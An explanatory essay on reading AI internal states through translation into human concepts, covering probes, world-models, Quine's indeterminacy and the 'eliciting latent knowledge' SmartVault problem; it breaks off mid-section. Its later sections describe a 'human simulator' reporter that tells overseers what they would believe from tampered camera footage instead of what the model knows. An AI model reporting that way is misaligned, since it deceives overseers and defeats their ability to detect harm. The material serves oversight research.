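# Reading a Program's Internal States by Translating Them into Human Concepts

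## Internal states, world-models and translation

A program that predicts events or chooses actions keeps a set of values while it works, and some of those values carry information about the world. This set of values is the program's internal state. Programmers can print the internal state of any program they run, but they cannot understand the printout for most modern artificial intelligence. Translating an internal state means using a fixed procedure to turn it into a statement in human terms. Researchers in AI safety want such translations because a program's internal state can contain information that its output omits, and because two programs can pass the same test by different methods, one of which fails outside the test.

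### The car in the garage

A navigation program in a parked car might store two numbers, 5.1 and −2.4. Its designer knows that the first is the car's distance in metres east of the front door and the second is its distance north, so a minus sign means south. The garage covers the ground from 3 to 7 metres east and from 0 to 6 metres south. Anyone who knows these facts can report that the car is in the garage whenever the first number is between 3 and 7 and the second is between −6 and 0.

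Someone who has only the printout cannot tell what the digits mean, because the digits do not specify the unit, the starting point or the direction of the axes. They could equally be a temperature and a bank balance. The word "garage" does not appear in the program either. It is the reader's category, and the translation rule supplies it.

In this example, a person chose how to store the position and could write that down in a manual, but nobody makes that choice for a neural network, a program built from layers of simple arithmetic whose settings come from training on examples. A language model, which runs chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, is a neural network that has learned to predict the next piece of a text. For each input, every layer produces a long list of numbers called an activation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares activations to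 neural activity in a brain, which is also hard to decode.

Daniel C, in a dialogue on how to identify the concepts inside an AI, points out that the meaning of a value depends partly on how the network computes it from the input and what later layers do with it. Copying out the value alone loses this information. Single positions in the list of values are also poor units to interpret. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe neurons that respond strongly to several concepts with no apparent relation. They add that in the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer of a language model reads and adds to, no operation singles out the individual axes, so rotating the whole coordinate system would leave the relevant computation unchanged.

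The car program would be similar if it stored four weighted sums, each a different mixture of the eastward distance, the northward distance, the fuel level and the radio frequency. No single stored number would be the distance east, but a person who knew the weights could still solve for all four quantities.

### What it is for a state to represent something

Philosophers of mind distinguish the vehicle of a representation, the thing inside the system, from its content, what the vehicle is about. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* applies this distinction to AI and illustrates it with a map, where the lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content. In the car, the two numbers are the vehicle and the car's position is the content. A translator starts with a vehicle and has to state its content.

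Researchers disagree about what ties an internal state to the thing it represents. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) reviewed how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists use the word "representation" and found four conditions that a researcher may require an internal state to meet: it carries information about something, meaning that it varies with that thing; the information is useful for the system's goals; the information is in a format that other parts of the system could easily use; and the system actually uses it. Requiring only the first gives a very broad notion of representation, under which a person's heart rate represents their excitement.

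Under the generous notion, a state also can't be wrong. Suppose a tow truck takes the car away while the navigation program is off. The stored numbers still give the car's position as the garage. "The car is in the garage" is now false, but it is still the right translation because the program will plan its next route from there. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) discusses the standard philosophical example of this problem, in which a horse in bad light triggers the state that dogs normally trigger. If the content of a state were whatever causes it, the state would mean "dog, or horse in bad light" and could never be wrong. Functional theories avoid this by basing content on what the system is set up to do with the state. This view is more useful for inspecting a program, since the program's mistakes are among the things worth finding. A translation is faithful if it is true of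 the internal state and depends on that state, whether or not the state is true of the world.

### World-models and conceptual schemes

The part of a program (or a mind) that represents how things are and predicts what will be observed is its world-model. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, offer a test for a piece of this, the representation of how things currently are. Write *w* for the state of the world, α for the process of observation that turns it into input, and *f*₁ for the part of the network that turns input into an internal state. The internal state contains a model of some aspect of the world if there are two simple functions, φ and *g*, such that

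φ(*w*) = *g*(*f*₁(α(*w*))).

Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner. The world is a living room, the observation is a camera image, and the aspect is the robot's position on a floor plan. The function φ maps the room to that position, *g* maps the network's internal state to it, and the two results must agree. Good performance is not sufficient for having a world-model. As Li and his co-authors note, a lookup table could predict every board position in tic-tac-toe, but it would be unhelpful to say that the table has a model of the game.

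When researchers fit *g* to data, they call it a probe, meaning a small classifier or similarly simple function that reads one chosen property from activations. In a close parallel to the car example, *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) describes a probe that reads the latitude and longitude of Manhattan intersections from a network's internal features. The researchers fitted it on 80 per cent of the intersections and tested it on the rest, where it accounted for 98.8 per cent of the variation in both coordinates. The same kind of probe on an untrained network with random settings accounted for 53 per cent of the variation in latitude and 47 per cent in longitude, so only the gap between the two results is evidence of learning.

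Even a large gap needs careful interpretation. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) examines static word vectors, which give each word one list of numbers based on how people use it. The vectors for eastern place names are closer to those for British spellings such as "organising", while the vectors for western place names are closer to those for words tied to American universities and cities. A probe can use these associations to estimate longitude roughly, even though the system contains no map.

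Intervention gives better evidence. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) recounts an experiment in which researchers used a probe for coordinates to find the relevant directions in a language model's activations. When they pushed the activations for a city away from the values the probe implied were correct, the model got markedly worse at naming the city's country. Pushing towards the correct values helped, but much less. In contrast, *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) cites work by Elazar and colleagues, who removed the information that probes used to tell nouns from verbs and other parts of speech in BERT, an earlier language model. BERT's ability to predict words barely changed, so it apparently made little use of that information, even though probes could read it.

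A world-model uses some set of categories and variables, called its conceptual scheme or, more often among AI researchers, its ontology. Programs that do the same job can have different ontologies. *Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (2025) compares models that find paths on small grids. One of them developed a coordinate system in its late layers, with nearly perpendicular directions for the two axes. Another grouped places by which moves were possible from them, so two distant corners with the same exits would be in the same cluster. Someone who looked in the second model's activations for how far east a place is would be using the wrong scheme.

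### What "fixed" adds

A translation procedure is a rule, fixed before use, that converts an internal state into a statement in human terms. Fixing the rule in advance is more important than it might seem.

Suppose the car's owner wants the car to be in the garage. If the owner may choose the starting point of the axes after seeing the numbers, some choice will always put the car there. The same freedom invalidates the formal test above. Li and his co-authors observe that if *g* may be any function, one can pick *g* first and define the "model" as whatever comes out, so they require both functions to come from classes of simple functions specified beforehand.

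Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved a strong version of this point in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. They showed that, under fairly weak assumptions, a map of unlimited complexity can match the internal states of any network to the steps of any algorithm. They also fitted such maps to language models with random settings, on a task that asks who receives something in a sentence. The maps scored 100 per cent, although the models could not do the task. Restricting the maps to linear ones removes the problem but may miss whatever a network encodes non-linearly, and the paper offers no principled way to choose between these two drawbacks.

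Researchers must limit the kind of translation rule before fitting it, and must keep the fitted rule unchanged when they apply it to the case of interest. This keeps both the reader's wishes and the results rewarded in the program's training from influencing the translation. A program that composes its own report for each case may produce the report that earned reward, whether or not it is true. A fixed rule prevents this at the time of reading, but training can still shape the internal states themselves if the reward depends on the readings.

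A fixed rule can still be incorrect. For example, a rule that confuses east with north will misplace the car every day. Judging whether a rule is correct requires a separate standard, the correspondence map, which pairs each state of the program's world-model with the matching state of the human's.

### Predicting, tracing and asking

Three other ways of learning about a program are easy to confuse with translation. A good example of how they differ comes from Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), which reports how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing out the steps.

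An observer can predict the program's behaviour here, the answer 95, without examining its internal states, and the same prediction would hold for a memorised table of sums. *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, an essay on matching concepts between minds, gives a more general example. Alice models a series of numbers as rolls of one biased die and Bob models them with a large neural net, yet they offer the same odds on every bet. An observer therefore can't infer either one's internal states from the odds.

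Tracing the mechanism means following the computation from input to output. When Anthropic's researchers did this for addition, they found parallel paths, including one that estimates the sum and another that computes its last digit exactly.

People can ask a program in words how it reached an answer. When users asked Claude how it had added two numbers, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people wrote, and learned to do arithmetic separately.

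Translation would take the activation on the second path and return something like "the last digit is 5". This tells us what the internal state is about, without necessarily explaining how it came about. In practice, translation overlaps with tracing a mechanism, because researchers who trace a mechanism usually have to label its parts, and each label is a small translation. In another of Anthropic's cases, the model had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The researchers translated an intermediate internal state as "Texas". When they replaced it with the one for "California", the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. This swap was a good test of the translation.

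Translating a program's internal states can also be hard to distinguish from asking the program about them, because some translators are language models that write fluent prose. Natural language autoencoders, for instance, turn an activation into a text description. But they work from the activation, whereas a person who questions a chat assistant gets only what it was trained to say.

### Two routes to a readable program

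One way to get readable states is to leave the program unchanged and build a separate translator, such as a probe. The translator can be applied to existing programs, and building it does not train the program to look good. The disadvantage is that the translator must handle whatever conceptual scheme training happened to produce.

The other way is to make the program produce legible states or output, which a person can follow and check without a separate decoder. Concept bottleneck models, as Barez and colleagues describe them, force the computation through a list of concepts that people chose beforehand, and lose accuracy when the list omits something relevant. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) presents a looser design. It splits the activation just before the output into contributions from known concepts, unknown concepts and a remainder, and every output score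 is a weighted sum of these. One can therefore calculate exactly how much each concept contributed to a prediction, but the unknown concepts far outnumber the known ones. Other proposals work on the output, and train an agent to explain its actions to the person who rewards it. They are relevant to the problem described in Arbital's *Informed oversight*, that an overseer may struggle to reward an agent correctly even when the overseer is the smarter of the two.

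Both routes work only if some human concept matches what the program reports. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information, and they allow that a network may have concepts with no natural human description. *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (2026) adds that researchers must break a large model into smaller objects to make it intelligible, which introduces boundaries that people drew. A neat label is therefore weak evidence that the model divides things up in the same place. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* grants that there might in principle be no faithful mapping between a network's concepts and a person's, but predicts that there is one, because the concepts already found in networks with current methods are not totally alien.

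A human concept can also be finer than anything in the program. A navigation program might store only which stretch of road the car is on and count the driveway and the garage as one stretch. Its state is then the same in both places, so no probe can recover the difference from that state, and a program trained to report the car's position in plain English could at best report "on the home stretch". If it reported "in the garage", the extra detail would be a confabulation, a fluent but false description of the program's state, even if the car was in the garage.

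## What makes a translation correct

A translation of a program's internal state is correct if it expresses in human concepts what the program's world-model represents as true. Most discussions of how to get such translations start from the same thought experiment about an imaginary building.

### The SmartVault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the SmartVault, a building built to keep a diamond safe. It has too many sensors and moving parts for a person to operate, so an AI system operates it. The core of the system is a predictor, which takes recent footage from the vault's camera and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the video the camera would record if the system carried out those actions. People rate predicted videos, a second model learns to imitate their ratings, and the system searches for actions whose predicted video gets a high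 rating from that model.

The raters need to understand only the video, not the actions, which makes the design useful but also dangerous. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake, or puts a picture of it in front of the lens, the video looks as good as one in which the diamond stays where it is, so the search doesn't favor plans that keep the diamond in place over plans that only appear to.

However, if the predictor predicts footage of a diamond because someone will tamper with the camera, its internal state must reflect the tampering somewhere. Suppose a thief places a screen with a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, and an hour later the screen rips and reveals an empty pedestal. To predict the later footage correctly, the predictor must already distinguish a diamond from a picture of one.

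Christiano and colleagues therefore want to attach a translator, which they call a reporter, to the predictor's internal state and ask it whether the diamond is still in the room. They hope for a direct translator, one that answers from what the predictor's world-model represents as true. People can train it only on cases where they are confident of the answer, but it has to be right even in cases where the video would fool them.

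### A map between two world-models

Christiano had written a formal version of the problem earlier in 2021. In it, a person's world-model is W = (S, P, Ω, O). S is the set of possible histories of the world, each of which specifies what objects there are and how they move. P assigns each history a probability. Ω is the set of possible observations, such as videos, and O maps each history to the observation it would produce.

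The program's world-model is W′ = (S′, P′, Ω, O′). Both models have the same Ω because the person and the program watch the same camera. The histories in S′ may contain quite different things from those in S, however. For example, the person might think in terms of rigid objects while the program tracks small parts that can join and separate.

The correspondence map c: S′ → S takes each of the program's histories to the matching human one. In this example it would group the parts into objects. The intended answer to a question *q*, after an observation ω, is

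IntendedAnswer(*q*, ω) = Answer(*q*, c(P′(*s*′ | O′(*s*′) = ω))).

The formula works from the inside out. First, the program keeps the histories that would have produced the footage ω and reweights them by P′. The map c then converts those probabilities into probabilities over human histories. The last step, Answer, is the ordinary human one of replying based on beliefs about human histories.

Suppose the program divides the vault and the streets around it into 1,000 positions, and the footage shows the diamond on its pedestal. Before the footage arrived, the program assigned a probability of 0.08 per cent to histories that produce this footage and leave the diamond in the vault. It assigned 1.9 per cent to histories that produce the same footage because a robber has rigged the camera and left with the diamond in a bag, and 0.02 per cent to histories that produce the footage and leave the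 diamond anywhere else. Dividing each figure by their total, 2 per cent, gives the program's new probabilities for where the diamond is: 4 per cent in the vault, 95 per cent in the bag and 1 per cent elsewhere.

Suppose 40 of the positions are inside the vault, with a probability of 0.1 per cent each. The bag is out on the street by now, in one of 10 positions with a probability of 9.5 per cent each, and the other 950 positions share the last 1 per cent. The human scheme has only two states, "in the vault" and "not in the vault". The map c sends 40 positions to the first and 960 to the second, and the probability of each state is the sum over the positions sent to it. This gives 4 per cent for "in the vault" and 96 per cent for "not in the vault", so the intended answer is "no". Anyone watching the video would say "yes", and a human simulator gives the answer that viewer would.

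"No" is the correct translation even if the program is mistaken and the diamond is safe, just as "in the garage" was correct for the towed car. And c doesn't have to be exact everywhere. If 5 of the 40 vault positions are in the doorway, people could reasonably disagree about whether those count as inside. Excluding them would lower the total from 4 per cent to 3.5, and the answer would still be "no".

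Christiano and colleagues use a slightly richer version in which the human categories are "Inside the SmartVault", "Inside a robber's pack" and "Out of the country". The predictor has a separate variable for what is at each position, and the translator searches the positions until it finds the diamond. Here c would have to check what surrounds the diamond as well as its position, because while a robber is still in the building, the diamond is both in the vault and in the robber's pack.

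The simplification is meant to catch bad methods. A program could work like a tidy probability model, at least in part, so a method for getting honest answers shouldn't fail if it does. Christiano doesn't think that human thought works like W, and nobody expects a trained network to be that tidy.

### Gavagai

The formula treats c as known, but an inspector has to find it, and there may be more than one candidate. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine raised this problem for human languages in 1960. In his example, a linguist meets a speaker of an unknown language. A rabbit runs past, the speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". To test this translation, the linguist asks "Gavagai?" in front of various animals and notes when the speaker agrees.

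The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* adds a second linguist, whose translation is "undetached rabbit part". This linguist will record the same pattern of agreement as the first, because wherever there is a rabbit there are also undetached parts of one. "Brief stage in the life of a rabbit" fits the pattern too. Pointing can't distinguish between these translations, since anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts and at its present stage.

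The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but would first have to work out which of the speaker's words means "same". A linguist who translates "gavagai" as "rabbit stage" can translate that word as "belongs to the same rabbit as", and all the speaker's answers will still fit. Quine concluded that there is no fact about which translation is right, a much stronger claim than that the linguist lacks the evidence to choose.

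Much of this indeterminacy is harmless for the SmartVault. If a translator's word for the diamond meant "undetached diamond part", the translator would still report correctly whether the diamond is in the vault. Quine accepted that whole sentences about the present scene can be matched reasonably well, and held that the indeterminacy lies in the individual words.

The dangerous mistranslation is "diamond, or a convincing picture of one". Quine's linguist can't rule out the equivalent for rabbits, because a convincing fake rabbit would also prompt the speaker to say "Gavagai". The linguist has only the speaker's behaviour to go on, and Quine thought that looking inside the speaker's head would be beside the point. Someone inspecting a program has an advantage over the linguist because they can look inside, and the predictor that forecasts the ripped screen has different states for the diamond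 and the picture. But even complete knowledge of the internals may not leave only one translation.

### One gate, two functions

*The indeterminacy of computation* (Fresco, Copeland and Wolf, 2021) gives an example where the internals are completely known and two descriptions still fit. An electronic gate has two inputs and one output, each either low (0.2 to 0.7 volts) or high (1.0 to 1.5 volts). The output is high only when both inputs are high.

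| Input voltages | Output voltage | If high means 1 | If high means 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| low, high | low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| high, low | low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

If high means 1, the gate computes AND, which gives 1 only when both inputs are 1. If high means 0, it computes OR, which gives 1 when at least one input is 1. Neither labelling is more correct than the other, so Fresco and colleagues conclude that it is indeterminate which function the gate computes.

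They also set limits on this conclusion. A gate that computes NOT turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, and swapping the labels gives NOT again, so the choice of labels doesn't affect what the gate computes. The same is true of a circuit made only of such gates. An observer also can't choose the voltages in the table, because they are a scientific hypothesis about the gate, which measurements could refute. If people could make up the voltages too, any object could count as computing anything.

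*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) similarly distinguishes interpretation from implementation. Calling a voltage "1" doesn't make the gate switch. Likewise, an activation's effect on later activations is part of how a neural network is organised, whatever meanings observers attach to the activation.

The surroundings can sometimes settle what the labels leave open. Fresco and colleagues recommend that a scientist who wants to know what a group of neurons computes should also study the structures next to it. Suppose the gate is in the SmartVault. Each input comes from a door sensor that gives a high voltage when its door is shut, and a siren sounds whenever the output is low. One engineer reads high as "safe" and describes an AND gate, since the building is safe only if both doors are shut. Another reads low as "danger" and describes an OR gate, since there is danger if either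 door is open. Both engineers are saying the same thing about the doors. An engineer who took a high input to mean "open" would be wrong, and checking the wiring would reveal the mistake.

An internal state's connections to the world and its role inside the program both help determine its correct translation. The connections make the states of simple sensors easier to translate, but they help less with the diamond, because the predictor's main connection to the diamond is the camera.

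### Making the teacher's answers true

A translator that learns from human answers is rewarded for agreeing with them. A logical objection to relying on this is that a sentence is true or false only under an interpretation, meaning an assignment of things to its words. If "diamond" stands for an egg, "The diamond is in the vault" is true as long as there is an egg in the vault. Training might therefore settle on a dictionary that makes all the teacher's answers true of the program's internal state but pairs "diamond" with something else entirely. The translator could follow this dictionary exactly, and its statements would all be true under it. There are so many possible dictionaries that it is easy to find one that makes the statements true.

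A false reading can easily match every label by luck. Suppose the program's state contains 10,000 yes-or-no values that have nothing to do with the diamond and vary from case to case like coin tosses. The teacher labels 10 cases. Each value has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching all ten labels, so about ten values will match by luck. With 20 labelled cases, the chance falls to about one in a million, and probably none of the values will match. But if the translator may also use comparisons, such as whether two values are the same, it has about 50 million pairs to try, and about 48 of them will match all 20 labels. The more kinds of readings the translator may use, the more labelled cases it needs to rule out the false ones.

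A reading that fits the old labels by luck is right only half the time on the next new case, so testing against new labels is a good defence against luck. The new labels must not follow logically from the old ones, because an interpretation that makes a set of sentences true also makes their logical consequences true, and questions with implied answers therefore test nothing.

A more systematic translator could also pass tests that use new questions, by working out what the teacher would say and then constructing a reading of the internal state that fits those answers. By Gödel's completeness theorem, any consistent set of sentences in standard logic has an interpretation that makes them all true, and logicians have procedures for constructing one.

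The philosopher Hilary Putnam used related results to argue that words have no determinate reference. David Lewis's answer, known as reference magnetism, was that some things are more natural candidates for a word's meaning than others, so when two interpretations fit equally well, the more natural one is correct. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses both positions.

Sutter and colleagues found the same looseness in networks. They proved that unrestricted maps can match almost any network to almost any algorithm. They assume that no two inputs produce the same internal state at any layer, and that for each possible output, every layer has some internal state that would produce it. They also assume that the inputs are countable, that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order, and that the network gets the task right.

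The result depends mainly on the first two assumptions. If every input leaves a distinct internal state, a sufficiently complicated map can recover the whole input from that state and carry out the algorithm's steps. If every output is produced by some internal state, the map can also find a state that makes the network give the same output as the algorithm. The network then appears to run the algorithm even though the map does the computation.

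As with the untrained language models, the match didn't require a network that could do the task. The researchers also tested a small network with random settings on a puzzle that asks whether two pairs of items are alike, with the items equal in both pairs or unequal in both. Their most complex map still scored over 80 per cent.

### Keeping the map simple

An obvious reply is to allow only simple maps, such as linear ones, which can rotate and rescale the activations but do little else. If a map can't carry out the algorithm itself, a good score can't be due to the map alone. This restriction blocks Sutter and colleagues' proof, and some of their evidence supports it. They tracked a 410-million-parameter language model through training, and it began to manage their sentence task only after about 3,000 steps. A complex non-linear map scored almost perfectly at every stage, even before training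 began. Linear maps improved roughly in step with the model and came close to a perfect score only at the end, as they should if they measure something in the model.

Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they can't give a formal reason to trust it. The linear maps sometimes scored higher on the task than the model did, so even they may have been computing part of the answer themselves.

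The reply assumes that the program stores the concept in a simple form, which may be false for some concepts. Christiano and colleagues imagine asking how many people are in a room when the predictor models the world in terms of low-level physics. Each extra layer between the human's concepts and the predictor's, from solid objects down to molecules, atoms and fields, makes the correct map more complicated. A strict enough limit on complexity would then exclude c itself.

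Simplicity also can't decide between the two readings of the AND/OR gate, because they are equally simple. It isn't obvious whose standard of simplicity should count, either. Quine pointed out that a linguist who translates a word as "rabbit" assumes that the speaker, like English speakers, has a short word for rabbits and none for rabbit stages. Researchers working on natural latents, which are hidden variables that different minds have reason to share, try to justify this kind of assumption.

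Even so, the restriction seems worth having. A good score from a restricted map is evidence that the translation is correct, and that evidence is stronger the more plausible it is that this program stores this concept in the permitted form.

### Testing the map with interventions

An inspector can also change the program's internal state and see whether the consequences fit the translation. Researchers often do this with an interchange intervention. They run the network on one input and replace the part of its state that supposedly carries some concept with the same part from a run on another input. If that part carries "the diamond is in the vault", then replacing it with the part from a run where the diamond is elsewhere should change the network's later behaviour as if the diamond had moved. The earlier swap of "Texas" for "California" supported a translation in this way.

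This test goes beyond correlation, and it's close to how Christiano and colleagues judge whether a program knows something. They rely on informal signs rather than a definition of knowledge. For example, some feature of the program's computation should reliably track the fact in question, and the tracking should help explain why the program predicts well. They also require an unambiguous question with two very different candidate answers, which in practice sets Quine's problem aside. They look for cases in which nobody would seriously doubt that the program knows the diamond is gone, and they think the field will have made a lot of progress by the time only debatable cases remain.

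But testing with interventions doesn't remove the need to limit the map's complexity. Sutter and colleagues' experiments used interchange interventions, and some of the scores on untrained language models were still perfect. The map determines what is swapped, so a powerful enough map can produce states that push the network to the required output.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) also points out that even if a detailed model and a simpler one respond alike to every corresponding intervention, this doesn't settle where the detailed model represents each of the simpler model's variables. To settle that, a researcher has to add an alignment. The alignment sorts the detailed model's variables into separate groups, one for each concept and one for leftovers, and gives a rule for reading each concept from its own group alone.

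The agreement also holds under any reversible re-coding of the detailed model, so it can't show that one coding is the true one. In the simplest case, again the gate, an engineer can force either input high or low and watch the output. The results will fit AND under one labelling and OR under the other.

New cases are a harder test for an overly powerful map. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences containing one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, its score fell sharply. Their theorem guarantees only that a perfect map exists, not that a map fitted to limited data will work on anything else. However, the maps had done well on held-out sentences that reused the familiar names, so the result of such a test depends on how different the new cases are. In the SmartVault, the cases that matter most are the ones where nobody knows the right label.

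### Translating before and after a change

Christiano considered a condition that needs no labels for the hard cases. Let *t* be a change that someone can describe in ordinary words, such as turning the camera slightly to the left. Let *f*(*t*, *s*) be the human state that results from making the change in state *s*, and *f*′(*t*, *s*′) the program's state after the same change. A correct map should satisfy

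c(*f*′(*t*, *s*′)) = *f*(*t*, c(*s*′)).

In words, changing the situation and then translating should give the same result as translating and then changing it.

Suppose that in the program's state *s*′ the diamond is gone and a picture hides the empty pedestal, and let *t* be "take away whatever is in front of the camera". The correct map *c* translates *s*′ as "diamond gone, camera blocked", and applying *t* in the human model then gives "diamond gone, view clear". Applying *t* to the program's state first and then translating gives the same result, because the new state has no diamond and no picture, which *c* translates as "diamond gone, view clear".

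Suppose a bad map, *m*, depends only on the footage. It translates *s*′ as "diamond present, view clear". Applying the change to that human state does nothing, because there is no obstruction to remove. Applying the change to *s*′ before translating exposes the empty pedestal, and *m* then gives "diamond gone, view clear". The two results differ on whether the diamond is present, so *m* fails the condition, and we can detect this without knowing where the diamond is.

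Christiano reached this condition from a rougher idea about continuity, that a tiny difference in the program's state should not completely change the correct map's translation. A map that judges by the footage can violate this, because it treats a perfect fake as a real diamond but a fake with a visible flaw as a fake. Turning the idea into a rule requires defining which of the program's states are close to each other. One could count how many stored values differ, but Christiano thought it very risky to assume that a small change in the stored values means a small change in the world. Describing changes in words seemed a better way to capture the same intuition.

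*f*′ is hard to specify because people know what it means to remove a picture from in front of a camera, but not what this does to the program's internal state. Training therefore has to find *f*′ together with the map, and the bad map can then satisfy the condition. If *f*′ leaves *s*′ unchanged, *m* gives "diamond present, view clear" before and after the change, and so does the human model. The equation holds because the error in *f*′ matches the error in *m*. Christiano could see no way to learn how such changes work inside the program except by copying them from the human model through the footage, which brings back the map that the condition was supposed to exclude.

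*REPL's and ELK*, a later proposal on an online forum, avoids part of this difficulty by using the passage of time as the change. The program can already predict its next state, so that part of *f*′ doesn't have to be learned. Training would look for a map that gives nearly the same result whether it translates the program's predicted next state, or translates the current state and a model of the human predicts the next one. One commenter objected that this assumes some of the hard parts, such as knowing how to find the state of the world according to the program or the human. Another agreed, and added that it seems to need a model of a human that can start from a translated state.

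The post's author replied by describing an experiment already under way in the Game of Life, a grid of squares that turn on and off by a fixed rule. The simulated human sees whether most squares in each 5-by-5 block are on or off, and the simulated AI sees the same for each 3-by-3 block.

This example also shows that the condition isn't enough on its own. The rule of the Game of Life treats left and right alike, so a map that mirrors the whole board would pass any test based only on how the board changes. We can rule that map out because both players observe the same board at the same time. In the SmartVault, the shared observation is the camera footage, which a thief can fake.

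*ELK prize results* describes later proposals from a competition run by Christiano's organisation, the Alignment Research Center. One requires the translator to be continuous, and another uses the translator to define interventions on the predictor.

Christiano also suggested starting from the reason to believe that c exists, which is that the person and the program are modelling the same world. A map might go from the program's state up to the possible states of that world, then down to the human's state, without passing through the footage. He found no way to turn this into an algorithm. The route through the footage is much easier to specify because it needs only P and O, which any model of the human already contains. Since the intended answer also needs c, training that favours simple solutions may find the wrong translator first.

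## Translators that report what a human would believe

The human simulator is a wrong translator that training may find first. It takes the predicted footage from the program's internal state, works out what a person would believe after watching it, and answers with that belief. It ignores everything else in the internal state, including any sign that someone will tamper with the camera.

### The simulator's formula

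As before, P is the person's probability for each history of the world, and O maps a history to the footage it would produce. The human simulator's answer to a question *q* after footage ω is

HumanAnswer(*q*, ω) = Answer(*q*, P(*s* | O(*s*) = ω)).

The intended answer uses the program's probabilities instead and carries them over with the map c.

Suppose that before watching the video, a person thinks the diamond is 95 per cent likely to be safe and 5 per cent likely to be stolen. They expect 2 per cent of thefts to come with a perfect fake video, and they assume that a safe diamond always shows up on camera. If the video shows the diamond, the probability that it is safe and appears on video is 0.95, and the probability that it is stolen and appears on video is 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001. The person therefore believes the diamond is safe with probability 0.95/0.951, or about 99.9 per cent, and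 the human simulator answers "yes". The direct translator answers "no", because the program's own world-model gave the diamond only a 4 per cent chance of being in the vault.

The person in this example reasons perfectly and allows for fake videos. But their world-model lacks whatever led the program to expect a rigged camera, so watching the video more carefully would not help.

### Why the training data can't separate them

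Christiano and colleagues suggest having a weak AI operate the vault, so that any attempt at tampering is easy to see and people can label the cases with confidence. They hope that a translator that answers these easy questions correctly will also answer the hard ones honestly.

The table shows how the two translators would answer "Is the diamond in the vault?" in five cases.

| What happened | Human label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
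|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touched the diamond | yes | yes | yes |
| A thief took it in full view | no | no | no |
| A thief left a clumsy fake | no | no | no |
| A thief left a good fake and the labeller missed it | yes | no | yes |
| A thief rigged the camera perfectly | none | no | yes |

Training changes the translator to lower its loss, which measures how badly its answers fit the labels. The two translators give the same answers in the first three cases, so they have the same loss, and adding more cases like these would not make their losses differ. Which translator training produces therefore depends on something other than the data, such as whether training tends to find simple rules first.

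The fourth case favours the wrong translator. If 3 of 10,000 labels are mistakes of this kind, the human simulator matches all 10,000 and the direct translator matches only 9,997. Predictable human mistakes do more harm than random ones because the human simulator can copy them, whereas neither translator can predict random mistakes.

Christiano and colleagues think these errors are probably manageable. Training could penalise an answer only when people are confident that another is better, and an AI critic could point out how a label might be wrong. If a handful of labels make training favour the simulator, researchers could find them by their unusual influence and check them again. But even with every error removed, the simulator would fit the labels as well as an accurate translator does.

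### Better-informed labellers

Christiano and colleagues look for something that breaks the tie by playing a game with two roles. A builder proposes a way to train the translator. A breaker then describes a program and a human for which this training could produce a translator that does well on the training cases but gives plainly false answers elsewhere. The breaker usually assumes that both the program and the human reason with a Bayes net, a set of variables and the probabilities that link them.

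The builder's first idea is to have one person operate the vault, try to fool the others, and then label whether the diamond is safe. Suppose people could think of 100 weaknesses in the camera's software. The operator thinks of weaknesses 7, 9 and 42 and uses number 9. An observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing wrong and concludes that the diamond is safe. A translator that imitates this observer gives an answer that doesn't match the operator's label, so its loss goes up.

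However, training could produce a simulator of a more thorough observer, one who checks all 100 weaknesses. This simulator would match the operator's labels wherever the direct translator did, but it would still miss an attack based on something no human knows, such as a way to corrupt the camera's memory through an unfamiliar property of its transistors.

The next idea is to teach the labellers more. AI assistants could do scientific research and explain the results until people understand the transistors too. Christiano and colleagues grant for the sake of argument that such assistants would be honest, but they worry that this approach might take too much computation. The program acquired its world-model through gradient descent, which adjusts a network's settings in small steps to reduce its loss. For some kinds of knowledge, this may take much less computation than research that people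 can follow. In their example, a future program that can explain why a given protein folds as it does might take far more computation to train than one that only predicts how proteins fold. They want a method that adds little to the computation the original program needs, so the labellers may have to stop learning before they catch up. Training can then produce a simulator of the best-informed human possible within that limit.

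The builder's third idea, a speculative technique called imitative generalization, avoids this problem by searching directly for the change to the human world-model that would let people predict the footage best. If it worked, people would have a world-model as good as the program's. But the best model for predicting footage may have no variable for "diamond" or "robber". People who adopted it could predict every pixel and still be unable to label the case, because they wouldn't know which part of the model represents the diamond.

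This is why Christiano and colleagues stop trying to improve the labels. Each improvement gives the translator a better-informed person to simulate, and at the limit, where the person has the program's own world-model, the map c is still missing. They call the search for this map ontology identification and compare it to receiving the source code of a simulation that contains our universe, along with a program that renders it as video. People might need only a few years to work out which parts of the code correspond to everyday objects, even if discovering the code themselves would have taken tens of thousands of years, and they might recognise the right correspondence once they saw it. How to turn that recognition into a rule for training a translator is still unsolved.

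### Penalties on the simulator

If the labels can't distinguish the direct translator from the human simulator, a penalty might. Training would then minimise the translator's loss plus a penalty for some feature that the human simulator has and the direct translator lacks.

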